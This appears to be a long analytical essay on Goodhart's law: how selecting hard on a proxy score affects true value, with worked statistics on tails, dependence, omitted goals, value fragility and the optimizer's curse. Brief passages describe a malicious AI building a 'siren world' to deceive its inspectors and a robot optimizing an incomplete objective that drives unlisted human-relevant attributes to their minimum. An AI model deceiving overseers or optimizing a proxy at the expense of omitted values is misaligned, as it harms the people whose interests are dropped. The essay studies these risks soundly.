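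El-Mhamdi and Hoang state in Theorem 5 that the correlation among the selected options becomes negative whenever W has the smaller index. Their proof supports this only when the indices differ by more than 1. For a smaller difference, the same formulas give a positive correlation, which is consistent with expected V continuing to grow.

If V has the heavier tail, the two parts swap roles, so W returns to its average and V supplies all of an extreme total. Suppose V is Pareto with α = 3 and a minimum of 1, and W is normal with a standard deviation of 3, more than three times that of V. Across all options, the correlation between U and V is only 0.28, and W usually contributes more than V to a total of 6. But V exceeds 15 in one option in 3,400, and W in only one in 3.5 million. The best of a million options therefore has an expected V of about 135, almost the same as if the chooser had selected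 on V alone.

In this case, the correlation between the score and V among the selected options rises towards 1, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove for power-law parts (Theorem 5). A score that is a poor guide to V among ordinary options can become an almost perfect guide among extreme options.

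## When the parts depend on each other

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* concludes that we can select as hard as we like when the error is independent and light-tailed. But errors often depend on the quantity being measured. For example, a sound meter that is accurate in a quiet side street may be very inaccurate beside a motorway.

When V and W depend on each other, selection above a threshold t multiplies the density of V at v by a factor proportional to

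P(W > t − v | V = v).

Because the distribution of W now changes with v, this factor no longer has to rise with v and can instead fall or peak anywhere. If the parts are jointly normal, the covariance alone determines whether V rises or falls. In general, light tails are not enough to make V rise, even if the error averages zero at every value of V.

### Errors that vanish for the best options

Suppose V is standard normal. When V lies between −1 and 1, W is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Otherwise W is zero. The sound meter is then unbiased everywhere and makes no errors on very quiet or very loud flats.

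With a threshold of 10, about one option in 2.3 million passes because an ordinary V has a very large error, while only one in 10^23 passes because V itself is above 10. Nearly every selected option therefore has a V between −1 and 1, and expected V cannot noticeably exceed 1.

Expected V tends to 1, the top of the noisy band, even though the band is centred on 0. An option at the top needs slightly less error to pass than one in the middle, and far out in a normal tail, a slight difference in the error needed greatly changes the chance of passing. With a threshold of 100, an option with V = 1 is about 64 billion times as likely to pass as one with V = 0. The next table compares this case with one in which the error is independent of V and has the same variance, 4, at every V.

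| Threshold | Expected V, error independent of V | Expected V, error only for V between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.96 |

The second meter is at least as accurate as the first for every flat, and for a third of them it has no error. Mild selection gives better results with the second meter, but strict selection gives far worse ones. When the error is independent of V, a selected option with a total of 10 typically has a V of 2 and an error of 8. High-V options are favored because they are as likely as any others to have large errors, and they need a slightly smaller error to reach the same total. If the meter stops overrating good flats but still overrates ordinary ones, the good flats' readings are too low for them to be chosen under strict selection.

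The noisy band can also lie below the average. If the meter is wrong only for flats with V between −3 and −2, the expected V of the selected flat tends to −2. This could not happen if the error were independent of V.

### Value that falls without limit

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove (Theorem 6) that expected V can fall to minus infinity even when the error has mean zero and the same variance at every V. In their example, −V has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so V is never positive. The error has a power-law tail whose index is 4 at V = 0 and drops towards 3 as V decreases, so the worst options have slightly heavier-tailed errors than the best.

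Options with V = −h become rarer as h grows, in proportion to e^(−h), but more likely to pass a high threshold. If we measure the threshold t in units of the error's scale, the chance of passing is roughly t^(−3)·e^(−ln t/(1 + h)). The product of this chance and e^(−h) is largest where 1 + h = √(ln t), so the typical V among selected options falls like −√(ln t). El-Mhamdi and Hoang attribute this to extreme selection moving V to where the error's tail is thickest.

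Expected V falls extremely slowly as the threshold rises. When the threshold is a million times the standard deviation of the error, only about one option in 10^21 passes, and expected V is about −3.5, compared with −1 before selection. No realistic search would be much more selective, so the theorem is mainly a warning that zero-mean error does not rule out this fall.

Light-tailed errors can do the same damage much sooner. Suppose V is standard normal and the error is zero for every option with V above 0. For the others, the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation |V|, so among these, worse options are harder to judge. The error is light-tailed at each V and across all options, where its tail falls roughly like e^(−t). The correlation between U and V is 0.82.

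| Threshold | Options that pass | Expected V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 41 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1 in 560 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1 in 6,800 | −1.0 |
| 10 | 1 in 15 million | −3.6 |

At higher thresholds, expected V keeps falling, roughly like −√t. Anyone who tested this score on the top few per cent of options would find it works very well.

Majka and El-Mhamdi study a dependent case with a heavy-tailed error. V is exponential with mean 1, and the chance that W exceeds x, given V = v, is

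e^(−v·((x/η)^α − 1)) for x above η.

Averaged over V, this makes W a Pareto quantity with minimum η and tail index α. But a large W is likely only when V is close to zero, so selecting for a high total drives V down to its minimum:

E[V | U > t] ≈ (η/t)^α.

If the two parts had the same distributions but were independent, the expected value of V would return to 1. In this example, W is always positive and its average is higher when V is small, so the example doesn't meet the zero-mean condition of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem.

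Majka and El-Mhamdi emphasize that V falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. With η = 1 and a threshold t of 100, expected V is one in ten thousand if α is 2 and one in a million if α is 3. This result reverses the usual association of heavy tails with harm, but it depends on measuring selection by the threshold. The share of options that pass is also about (η/t)^α, so expected V roughly equals that share, whatever α is. A lighter tail only means that fewer options reach a given threshold.

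The same two distributions can also be joined the other way, so that the option with the highest W always has the highest V. With α = 3 and η = 1, the top millionth of options then has an expected V of 14.8, compared with about 1 under independence and 0.000001 in Majka and El-Mhamdi's version. Predicting which of these three values to expect therefore requires knowing how V and W depend on each other, in addition to their separate distributions.

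### What a correlation guarantees

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a case in which they did not choose the dependence directly. A program recommends content to a user over 100 rounds, and each piece of content is a number. The user likes content close to their current taste, which drifts towards what they have already seen. After each round, the user reports whether they would have preferred a higher or a lower number, and the program adjusts. The options are 100,000 versions of the program, which differ in the size of their adjustments.

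Each version's score is the satisfaction it would produce if the user's original taste had a weight of 50 against the content seen so far. The actual weight is only 5, so the content changes the user's taste much more than it would at a weight of 50. Across the 100,000 versions, the correlation between the score and the true satisfaction was 0.8. The version with the highest score (61,099) had a true satisfaction of 986, while the best version had a true satisfaction of 56,539.

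El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not find this compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice. They note that the discrepancy looks heavy-tailed, and suspect that feedback loops produce such tails. The satisfaction formula may contribute just as much. A round in which the content matches the user's taste exactly scores 100,000 points, more than the winner scored in all its rounds combined, while a miss by 0.1 scores about 100. A version can therefore win through a few near-exact matches, which a small change in the user's behaviour turns into misses.

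How much protection does a correlation give if we assume nothing else about the dependence? Measure U and V in standard deviations from their means and write

V = ρU + √(1 − ρ²)·ε,

where ρ is their correlation. The leftover ε has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with U, but it may depend on U in any other way. If selection keeps the top share q of options, and their average score is m, then

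average V ≥ ρ·m − √(1 − ρ²)·√(1/q − 1 − m²).

To see why, let L be 1/q for the options kept and 0 for the rest, so that the average of ε after selection is E[Lε]. Since ε has mean zero and is uncorrelated with U, this equals E[(L − 1 − mU)·ε]. The term in brackets has variance 1/q − 1 − m², so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average is at most √(1/q − 1 − m²) times the standard deviation of ε. For any q, there is a leftover that attains this bound.

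The table compares this guarantee with the average V under a jointly normal distribution, when the scores are normal.

| Options kept | ρ = 0.7, guaranteed | ρ = 0.7, jointly normal | ρ = 0.9, guaranteed | ρ = 0.9, jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top half | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| top 20% | −0.04 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 1.26 |
| top 10% | −0.51 | 1.23 | 0.52 | 1.58 |
| top 1% | −5.0 | 1.87 | −1.8 | 2.40 |

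A correlation of 0.9 thus guarantees some benefit from keeping the top 10%, but it doesn't guarantee any from keeping the top 1%. It is measured across all the options, and the top 1% are such a small share of them that V can be terrible there without changing the correlation much.

### Dependence in the far tail

Someone who plans to select very strictly needs a measure of dependence that looks only at extreme options. One such measure is *tail dependence*,

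λ = the limit, as p → 0, of P(V is in its top share p | U is in its top share p).

λ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on how the options rank on U and V. It is zero exactly when options with U near its record almost never have V near its record. *On the Relation Between Extremal Dependence and Concomitants* (Khorrami Chokami and Kratz, 2023) connects λ with the concomitant of the highest score.

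For a jointly normal pair, λ is zero whenever the correlation is below 1. Another joint distribution with the same correlation can behave quite differently. For example, we can turn a normal pair with a correlation of 0.7 into a Student t pair with three degrees of freedom and the same correlation by multiplying both numbers by the same random factor, one that is usually close to 1 but occasionally very large. The chance that an option in the top share p by score is also in the top share p by V is as follows:

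| Top share p | Normal pair | Student t pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 46% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 45% |
| one millionth | 4% | 45% |
| limit (λ) | 0 | 45% |

In a sample of 1,000 options, ten are in the top 1% by score. About three of these would also be in the top 1% by V if score and V were jointly normal, and about five if they were jointly Student t. It is hard to tell the two distributions apart from such small counts, but the chance that an option in the top millionth by score is also in the top millionth by V differs between them by a factor of twelve.

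V can be far above average when U is extreme, even if λ is zero. In the normal case, the best of a million options has an expected V of 3.4 standard deviations above average. Khorrami Chokami and Kratz use a second coefficient, which Ledford and Tawn introduced, to distinguish between cases where λ is zero. It is ½ for independent quantities and higher when extremes tend to occur together. For a normal pair it is (1 + ρ)/2, or 0.85 when the correlation ρ is 0.7.

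The Student t pair also shows that dependence can prevent the harm heavy tails do. V and W share the random factor, so they tend to be large together, rather than one of them making up all of an extreme total. If an option's score is u standard deviations above average, its expected V is 0.7·u standard deviations above average, the same as in the normal case, however large u is.

The prediction is much less precise than in the normal case, though. Among options with very high scores, V has a standard deviation of about 0.5·u, so the spread grows as fast as the average. About one winner in sixteen has a V below the average of all options, which would almost never happen for a normal pair with the same correlation and a million options.

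The value of λ also does not show how V and W share an extreme total. It is ½ when V and W are independent Pareto quantities with the same index and scale, even though one of them then supplies nearly all of the total.

### A rare class of options

The parts can also depend on each other because there is more than one kind of option. Manheim and Garrabrant call it *extremal Goodhart* when options with extreme scores differ from the ordinary ones on which the relation between score and goal was observed. They distinguish two ways this happens.

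In the first, which they call model insufficiency, a single relation holds everywhere, but the chooser has only an approximation to it. People often fit a straight line or another simple curve because the higher-order terms are small in the data they have. Suppose V = U − U³/100. For scores up to 2, this is almost indistinguishable from V = U, since a score of 2 gives a V of 1.92. But V peaks at a score of 5.8 and falls back to zero by a score of 10. A standard normal draw exceeds 5.8 about once in 250 million draws.

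In the second, a change in regime, the relation changes beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for, which changes the relation between measured wind speed and damage at the top of the scale. Wind speed also varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, so even a perfect model of the lower region fails in the upper one.

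A different relation may also apply to a few options scattered among the rest, distinguished only by often scoring highly. Suppose that 9,999 listings in 10,000 are ordinary, with standard normal scores and a V that has a correlation of 0.7 with the score. The remaining one is of an odd kind, with a score drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and a V that is always −5.

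| Threshold | Listings that pass | Odd listings among them | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 0.07% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 0.5% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1 in 29,000 | 7% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1 in 1.1 million | 68% | −2.3 |
| 6 | 1 in 7.4 million | 99% | −4.9 |

The odd listings lower the overall correlation only from 0.700 to 0.699, and a sample of 1,000 listings contains none of them nine times out of ten. Both kinds have light-tailed scores, so a test of the tails would not reveal the problem either, unless the sample were large enough to include the odd kind. Because the odd kind's scores have a heavier tail than the ordinary kind's, odd listings make up most of those above a high enough threshold, however rare they are overall.

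### Siren worlds

A thought experiment about *siren worlds* applies this reasoning to a choice among all possible futures. Someone looks through detailed descriptions of future worlds and picks the one that looks best. A siren world looks irresistible on inspection but hides something dreadful. The story starts with a malicious AI that designs such a world to deceive its inspectors, but the problem can arise without a designer. Any siren world that can be described is already among the options, so a complete search will find it.

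A milder kind is the *marketing world*, which has nothing in particular hidden in it but is exceptionally good in appearance. People there might spend their days announcing that they are happy in case someone is checking, which people in a truly happy world wouldn't do.

The proposed remedy is to search less. Suppose one world in 10^100 is acceptable, one in 10^120 is misleading, and any misleading world outscores every acceptable one. A random search of N worlds would then find, on average, N/10^100 acceptable worlds and N/10^120 misleading ones.

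| Worlds examined | Acceptable worlds found | Misleading worlds found |
|---|---|---|
| 10^90 | almost surely none | almost surely none |
| 10^110 | about 10^10 | almost surely none |
| 10^130 | about 10^30 | about 10^10 |

A search of 10^110 worlds ends with a misleading one only about once in 10^10 times, while a search of 10^130 almost always does. A wide range of search sizes between 10^100 and 10^120 are large enough to find something good but too small to find a misleading one.

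Critics reply that a smaller search doesn't change the proportions, since misleading worlds are 10^20 times rarer than acceptable ones in a random sample of any size. This is true, but the chooser picks the world with the highest score, and by assumption any misleading world outscores every acceptable one. The critics' point does suggest a safer rule, stopping at the first world that passes inspection. If only acceptable and misleading worlds pass, this rule selects a misleading one once in 10^20 times, ten billion times less often than choosing the best of 10^110.

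A more serious objection is that nothing shows that misleading worlds are rarer than acceptable ones, or that they score higher. If they were more common, no size of search would be safe, and if they scored no higher, a longer search would do no harm. The score is also supposed to be the chooser's best estimate of value. The highest-scoring world is not the best one, but that is no reason to think it is worse than a random world with a lower score. If score and value were unrelated among the worlds that pass inspection, picking the highest score would on average be as good as picking at random.

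Defenders have an answer on each point. A siren world has to contain both the horror and the means of hiding it, which should make it more complicated than an honest world and therefore rarer. As for the scores, seeming good and being good compete for the same effort, so a world that puts all its effort into impressing should outscore one that puts some elsewhere. This second answer makes it plausible that the highest-scoring world is a marketing world, but not that such a world is worse than average, since a world can put much of its effort into display and still be pleasant to live in. The objection therefore stands. The numbers illustrate what follows from two assumptions, one about frequency and one about scores, neither of which is based on measurements.

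Another version of the remedy restricts the search to worlds that could result from 25 important yes-or-no decisions. That leaves 2^25 worlds, or about 33 million, which seems far too few to include a misleading one, provided that none of the decisions hands control to something that itself searches for high scores. But if the frequencies above applied, there would also be far too few to include an acceptable one. The proposal works only if the decisions make acceptable worlds at least 10^92 times as common as in the whole space without making misleading ones similarly more common. This is plausible for ordinary decisions, such as which charities to support, because people chose those decisions for their likely effect on the world rather than for how the result would look to an inspector.

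## Several sub-objectives, compromises and omitted goals

A tenant usually cares about more than price and quiet. She may also want light, a short commute and a decent landlord. Each of these is a sub-objective, so the remainder W is a sum of other goals. This section covers how a large search divides its gains among them and what happens to a goal that the score leaves out.

### Dividing the gains among 25 goals

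Suppose the score is the sum of 25 independent goals, each with a standard normal distribution. The best of a million options has an expected total of 24.3, or 0.97 per goal. Selecting for one goal alone would raise its expected value to 4.86 and leave the other 24 at their average of zero. Selecting for the total therefore achieves a fifth as much on each goal as selecting for that goal alone, but the total is five times as high because all 25 goals improve.

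The winner still does worse than an average option on about four of the 25 goals, because its score on each goal varies by about one standard deviation around the expected 0.97.

If the goals have Pareto distributions with α = 3 and a minimum of 1, the best total is about 432. One goal supplies about 396 of this, and the others have their usual average of 1.5 each. The large goal is random, so any particular goal is the large one in only one search in 25. Its average in the winning option is 17, compared with 135 if we selected for that goal alone.

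Someone who insists on balance could choose the option whose worst goal is least bad. With normally distributed goals, this rule keeps about two thirds of the gain in the total. With Pareto-distributed goals, it keeps only about 2%, raising the total from 37.5 for an unselected option to 45.

Weights change the shares. If goal i has weight wᵢ, its correlation with the score is wᵢ divided by the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. The concomitant formula then gives its expected value in the best of a million normal options:

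4.86·wᵢ / √(w₁² + … + w₂₅²).

When the goals are Pareto-distributed, a goal's weight multiplies its scale, so the chance that goal i is the large one is proportional to wᵢ³. In the next table, one goal's weight varies while the other 24 each have a weight of 1.

| Weight of the goal | Its expected value (normal) | Expected value of each other goal (normal) | Chance that it is the large one (Pareto) |
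|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 4% |
| 2 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 25% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 0.69 | 84% |
| 10 | 4.36 | 0.44 | 98% |

Doubling the weight of a normally distributed goal nearly doubles its expected value and reduces the expected values of the others very little. Giving a Pareto-distributed goal five times the weight makes it almost certain to be the goal on which the selected option scores highest.

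### The frontier of best trade-offs

A tenant may be unable to say how much quiet she would give up for a lower rent. She can still rule out any flat that is both noisier and more expensive than another. The remaining flats form the frontier of best trade-offs.

With two independent goals, such as low price and low noise, few options are on the frontier. If we rank the options from cheapest to most expensive, the option in place k is on the frontier only if it is the quietest of the first k, which has probability 1/k. The expected number on the frontier is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or about 14 for a million options, whatever the distributions of price and noise. With 25 independent goals, about 98.9% of a million options are on the frontier, so someone who refuses to weigh the goals against one another can rule out only about 1.1% of them.

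Whether a compromise is worth having depends on the shape of the frontier. If both goals are normal, the formula with weights puts the expected position of the best option on a circle of radius 4.86 for any non-negative weights, so the frontier bulges outward. An option at one end scores 4.86 on one goal and 0 on the other, while an even compromise scores 3.44 on each, for a higher total of 6.87.

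Replacing each goal x with e^x makes both goals lognormal. An option at one end of the frontier then typically has about 129 on one goal and 1 on the other, for a total of about 130. The even compromise has about 31 on each, for a total of about 62, because the frontier now bulges inward over most of its length. A tenant who adds up the two numbers therefore does best with a flat that is extreme on one of them. This is true only when the search is large, since with ten options the ends and the middle have about the same total.

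If one goal is normally distributed and the other lognormally distributed, the frontier is fairly close to a straight line. Lowering the lognormal goal from 129 to 84 lets the chooser get two standard deviations of the normal goal, and lowering it to 46 allows three. Some compromises are then nearly as good as the ends of the frontier, or slightly better, depending on the weights.

All three frontiers contain the same 14 or so options, because replacing x with e^x changes the distances between options but not their ranking on either goal. Heavy tails therefore seem to discourage compromise only if the chooser's satisfaction rises in proportion to the heavy-tailed quantity. If each doubling of a quantity is worth the same to her, she values its logarithm, and lognormal goals favour compromise just as normal ones do. The tails therefore need to be measured on the scale of value, which may differ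 from the scale of the data.

Selection can also make goals look more opposed than they are. If scores on two goals are independent and normally distributed, their correlation is zero across all options but −0.82 among the top 1% by total. This is because an option that scores low on one goal must score high on the other to be selected. Someone who sees only a shortlist of flats may therefore conclude that cheap flats have to be noisy.

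### A goal with zero weight

An omitted goal that is independent of the score stays at the average of the option space, as damp does when it is unrelated to price and quiet. If the omitted goal is correlated with the others, it moves with them. Suppose the 25 normal goals each have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, and the score adds up only 24 of them. In the best of a million options, each of the 24 has an expected value of 2.3 and the omitted goal has 2.0, so leaving it out of the score lowers its expected value very little.

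A slightly negative correlation can reverse this. Suppose the 25 goals always add up to the same amount, as they would if every option divided a fixed budget among them. The correlation between any two goals is then −1/24, or about −0.04, which is too small to notice in a sample of a few hundred options. But because the sum is fixed, a higher total on 24 goals means a lower value on the omitted one. In the option with the highest total on those 24 goals out of a million, the omitted goal has an expected value of −4.86, and each of the others gains only 0.20 on average.

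The computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that a system optimizing an objective that depends on only some of the variables it controls will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables. A variable goes to an extreme when moving it allows more of something the objective counts, so optimization puts no pressure on a variable that affects neither the objective nor the limits on what is possible.

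### Competing for a shared budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this condition. A state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. A robot works to increase a score that depends on only J of these attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each of those J. Increasing any attribute uses more of a shared budget, and each attribute has a minimum level. The robot changes the state gradually, always within the budget, until the score approaches its highest possible level.

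By their Theorem 1, if the state settles, every attribute left out of the score ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed budget to raise an attribute in the score. The score would then rise, so the state could not have settled.

Ending at the floor need not be terrible if the floor is high enough. Theorem 2 shows that the loss has no limit if, roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad. Under that condition, however low a level of utility we choose, the final state is at or below it if the floor of some unmentioned attribute is low enough.

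The condition holds, for example, when attributes become less valuable relative to their cost as they increase, and a few further requirements are met. It fails if attributes are perfect substitutes. If two attributes trade off one for one within a shared budget and utility is their sum, the robot can move any amount from one to the other without changing utility. If each attribute x instead contributes −e^(−x) and both start at 0, moving five points from one to the other lowers utility from −2 to about −148.

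Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can sum to at most 100. The score includes only revenue and engagement. The next table shows one possible path, on which the two attributes in the score stay equal to each other, as do the two omitted ones.

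| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimizing the incomplete score raises utility until the score reaches 10, then lowers it. Utility falls by almost two points over the last seventh of a point of score. The loss is limited in this example because negative amounts also have positive squares and would use up the budget. The robot therefore stops at zero, with 71% of the best possible utility. So the example shows utility rising and then falling, but not the unlimited loss of Theorem 2.

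The model lets the search run to the end, while best-of-n selection searches only n options and so cannot move an omitted goal as far. The bound on KL divergence implies that selecting the best of a million options lowers the expected value of a normally distributed goal by at most 5.06 standard deviations, even if the goal competes directly with everything in the score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every unmentioned attribute constant. Raising a suitably chosen score then also raises utility, though they admit this is hard to arrange for attributes nobody has listed. The second is for the person to keep revising the score so that it covers whichever attributes currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot moves slowly enough between revisions and never lowers an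 attribute without using the freed resources. If the robot may waste resources, the only safe instruction is to switch off at once.

### Is value fragile?

The distinction between independent and competing goals also matters to a dispute about the long-term future. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that the future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it were shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality. He adds that there is more than one dimension of value whose loss alone would ruin everything else.

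He imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. Another might value the feeling of discovery or friendship but not real discoveries or real friends, and so live in an illusion. A third might make real discoveries but have no conscious experience with which to enjoy them.

These examples assume that the missing dimension ends up near nothing and that the other dimensions are worth little without it. If value were a sum of 25 independent, normally distributed goals, omitting one would slightly raise the scores on the other 24. The essay relies on Yudkowsky's earlier writing for most of its supporting argument, so the examples illustrate both assumptions more than they establish them.

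If an omitted goal doesn't compete for resources, whether it ends up near zero depends on the reference distribution. In random arrangements of matter, hardly anything is alive, so the average amount of friendship is practically zero. Among futures that people might plausibly bring about, the average could be substantial. Competition for resources could push the omitted goal to its minimum under either distribution.

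Yudkowsky's broader claim, about minds whose goals have nothing to do with ours, requires weaker assumptions. If such a mind arranges the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible, the result is bad by human standards even if human value is just the sum of its parts, because the average arrangement is worthless to us and every human goal competes with paperclips for matter.

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a general argument that would also cover small differences in values. Two sets of values may agree about the options people usually face, but the correlation between them might break down in the far larger space that an extreme search covers. The best option according to one set would then be worth no more than a random option according to the other. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, and says that somebody would have to explain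 when and why the correlation breaks down.

The results about tails partly explain this. Suppose one person's values are S + A and another's are S + B, where S is what they share and A and B are what each cares about alone. Suppose also that all three parts are independent and normal, and that the two totals have a correlation of 0.9. If the first person picks the best of a million futures, the second person values it at 4.4 standard deviations above average, compared with 4.86 if they had chosen for themselves. The second person loses a tenth of the possible gain, and searching more futures would not change that proportion.

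Carlsmith's version of the argument therefore needs a different premise. The premise could be that A has a sufficiently heavier tail than S, so that the second person's expected value returns to the average, as in the theorem of Kwa and colleagues. It could also be that the correlation of 0.9 holds only among familiar options. If the shared part S has the heavier tail instead, extreme search brings the two people's valuations closer together.

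Carlsmith also points out that the argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of one perfect experience, or with life in an experience machine, so by the standard of *Value is Fragile* their ideal futures are worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree on most everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who want only to prevent suffering and might prefer an empty universe.

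If any difference in values were enough to ruin the outcome, a person could not even trust a later self who had read one more book. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion and thinks that many people's ideal futures would be far better than paperclips by his standards. Another way to avoid it is to suppose that people would agree if they reflected for long enough, but he calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

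### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *No Easy Eutopia*, part of the Better Futures series from the research organisation Forethought. They call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They count one future as twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of extinction is as good as the second for certain. They argue that only a narrow range of futures is mostly great, and that even a peaceful world of a hundred billion happy, free people could fall far short.

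One of their arguments treats the value of the future as a product of factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A world of happy and free clones would score very high on happiness and freedom but low on diversity, so its value would be low. In their toy model the factors are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The table compares the product of five such factors with their plain average. Like their example, it takes the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future.

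| | Product of five factors | Average of five factors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 | 0.59 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Futures with at least half the value of the 99.9th percentile | 1.6% | 69% |

The factors have the same distributions in both columns, so mostly-great futures are rare in one and common in the other only because the factors combine differently.

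The result also depends on the model's assumption that the factors are independent. If all five factors always had the same value, the mean of the product would be one sixth instead of one thirty-second, and 13% of futures would reach half the value of the best feasible one, even though no factor would be better on average. The factors could plausibly be correlated, since a society that thinks carefully about one moral question probably thinks carefully about others.

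A rare outcome is also easy to reach if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, gives the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers look for those shapes. In the toy model, 300 random futures would include at least one mostly great future 99% of the time, and a chooser who scored all five factors would find it.

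Suppose the chooser picks the best of a million futures by the product of four factors and overlooks a fifth, which is independent of them. The four will all be close to 1, and the fifth will be uniform between 0 and 1, so the expected value is just under a half. The chance of a mostly great future is still about 74%, or about 41% if she overlooks two factors. In this model, then, overlooking one factor still leaves much of the expected value. Nearly all of it would be lost only if the omitted factor were close to zero in nearly all futures, or competed with the others for resources until it reached a floor of zero.

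A reply titled *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls it a major mistake to restrict every factor to positive values, because the future could easily have negative value. This objection is serious, because if the overlooked factor is negative, raising the other four makes a bad future worse. A product is also an awkward way to represent harm, because two negative factors would give a positive product.

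The same reply argues that with hundreds of factors, an average future could have only about 10^(−20) of the value of a near-best one. That figure depends on what counts as near-best. With a hundred independent uniform factors, the mean is about 10^(−30) of the value of a future with every factor at 1, but such a future is not feasible in Moorhouse and MacAskill's sense. A future at the 99.99th percentile has only about 10^(−29) of that maximum value, so the mean is roughly a tenth of the 99.99th percentile. The median is much lower than the mean, at about 6 × 10^(−15) of the 99.99th percentile, because a few extraordinary futures account for nearly all of the mean.

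### The best use of resources

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an argument that does not assume value is a product of several factors. On some moral views, value is proportional to the resources devoted to good ends, so the best future puts nearly all resources to the best use. They suggest that the distribution of value per unit of resources has a heavy tail, which would make most other uses far worse than the best.

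As evidence, Moorhouse and MacAskill cite heavy tails in wealth, city sizes and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes, as well as surveys of people's experiences. In one survey, over half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the second most intense. If intensities were independent draws from a Pareto distribution, the share would be one half at α = 1, where the tail is so heavy that the mean is infinite. But people can hardly measure such ratios from memory, and Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the surveys as preliminary.

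Even with a very heavy tail, how much people lose when someone else chooses the use depends on whether their valuations are extreme for the same uses. Suppose there are a million possible uses, and each person's valuation of them is Pareto with α = 3. If two people's valuations are independent, the use that one of them likes best is worth 1.5 on average to the other, compared with 135 for the other's own favorite. If their valuations are extreme for the same uses, the other loses little. The argument therefore requires both heavy tails and low tail dependence between the values used to steer the future and those used to judge it.

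On other moral views, value has an upper limit, and a large civilisation can get near that limit even if it uses its resources inefficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most such views are still hard to satisfy. If a view puts separate limits on the total good and the total bad, and a single star system of flourishing lives gets halfway to the upper limit, then a single star system of misery gets halfway to the lower one. A civilisation spread over billions of galaxies would have to be almost free of misery to count as mostly great. On such a view, the value of the future depends mainly on how often things go badly, and hardly on the upper tail of value per unit of resources.

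## When the score is only an estimate of value

Anyone ranking possible futures, charities or flats has to estimate what each is worth, and those estimates can be wrong. When the score U is an estimate of the true value V, the remainder W is error, which is worth nothing to the chooser. She therefore needs to know how far to trust the highest estimate, and whether the option with that estimate is the right one to take.

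### Why the winner disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who takes estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment. In their simplest example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by that much on average. The average shortfall is 2.0 with 30 options and 4.9 with a million.

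All the estimates are unbiased, meaning that if the chooser estimated the same option repeatedly, the errors would average zero. But she picks an option only when its estimate is the highest, which tends to happen when its error is large and positive. In the example, each option is picked a third of the time, and its error then averages +0.85. In the other two thirds of cases its error averages −0.42, which brings the average over all cases to zero.

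The same holds for any unbiased estimates, whatever the distribution of their errors and whether or not the errors are independent. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate of the truly best option, which on average equals that option's true value. That true value is at least as high as the winner's. So, on average, the winner's estimate is at least as high as its true value.

The effect is smaller when the options differ in true value. The next table still has three options with a standard error of 1, but their true values are evenly spaced.

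| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These figures come from *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original paper gave only 0.22 for a gap of 1 because of a simulation error.

A decision can be sound even though its estimate is too high. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) describes a plan in which chance determines the situation and the decision-maker then takes the better-looking of two actions. That choice is right in every situation, but averaging the winning estimates overvalues the plan as a whole. Gelman compares this to the winner's curse in auctions. The firm that bids lowest for a building contract has probably underestimated the cost, and may lose money on the job.

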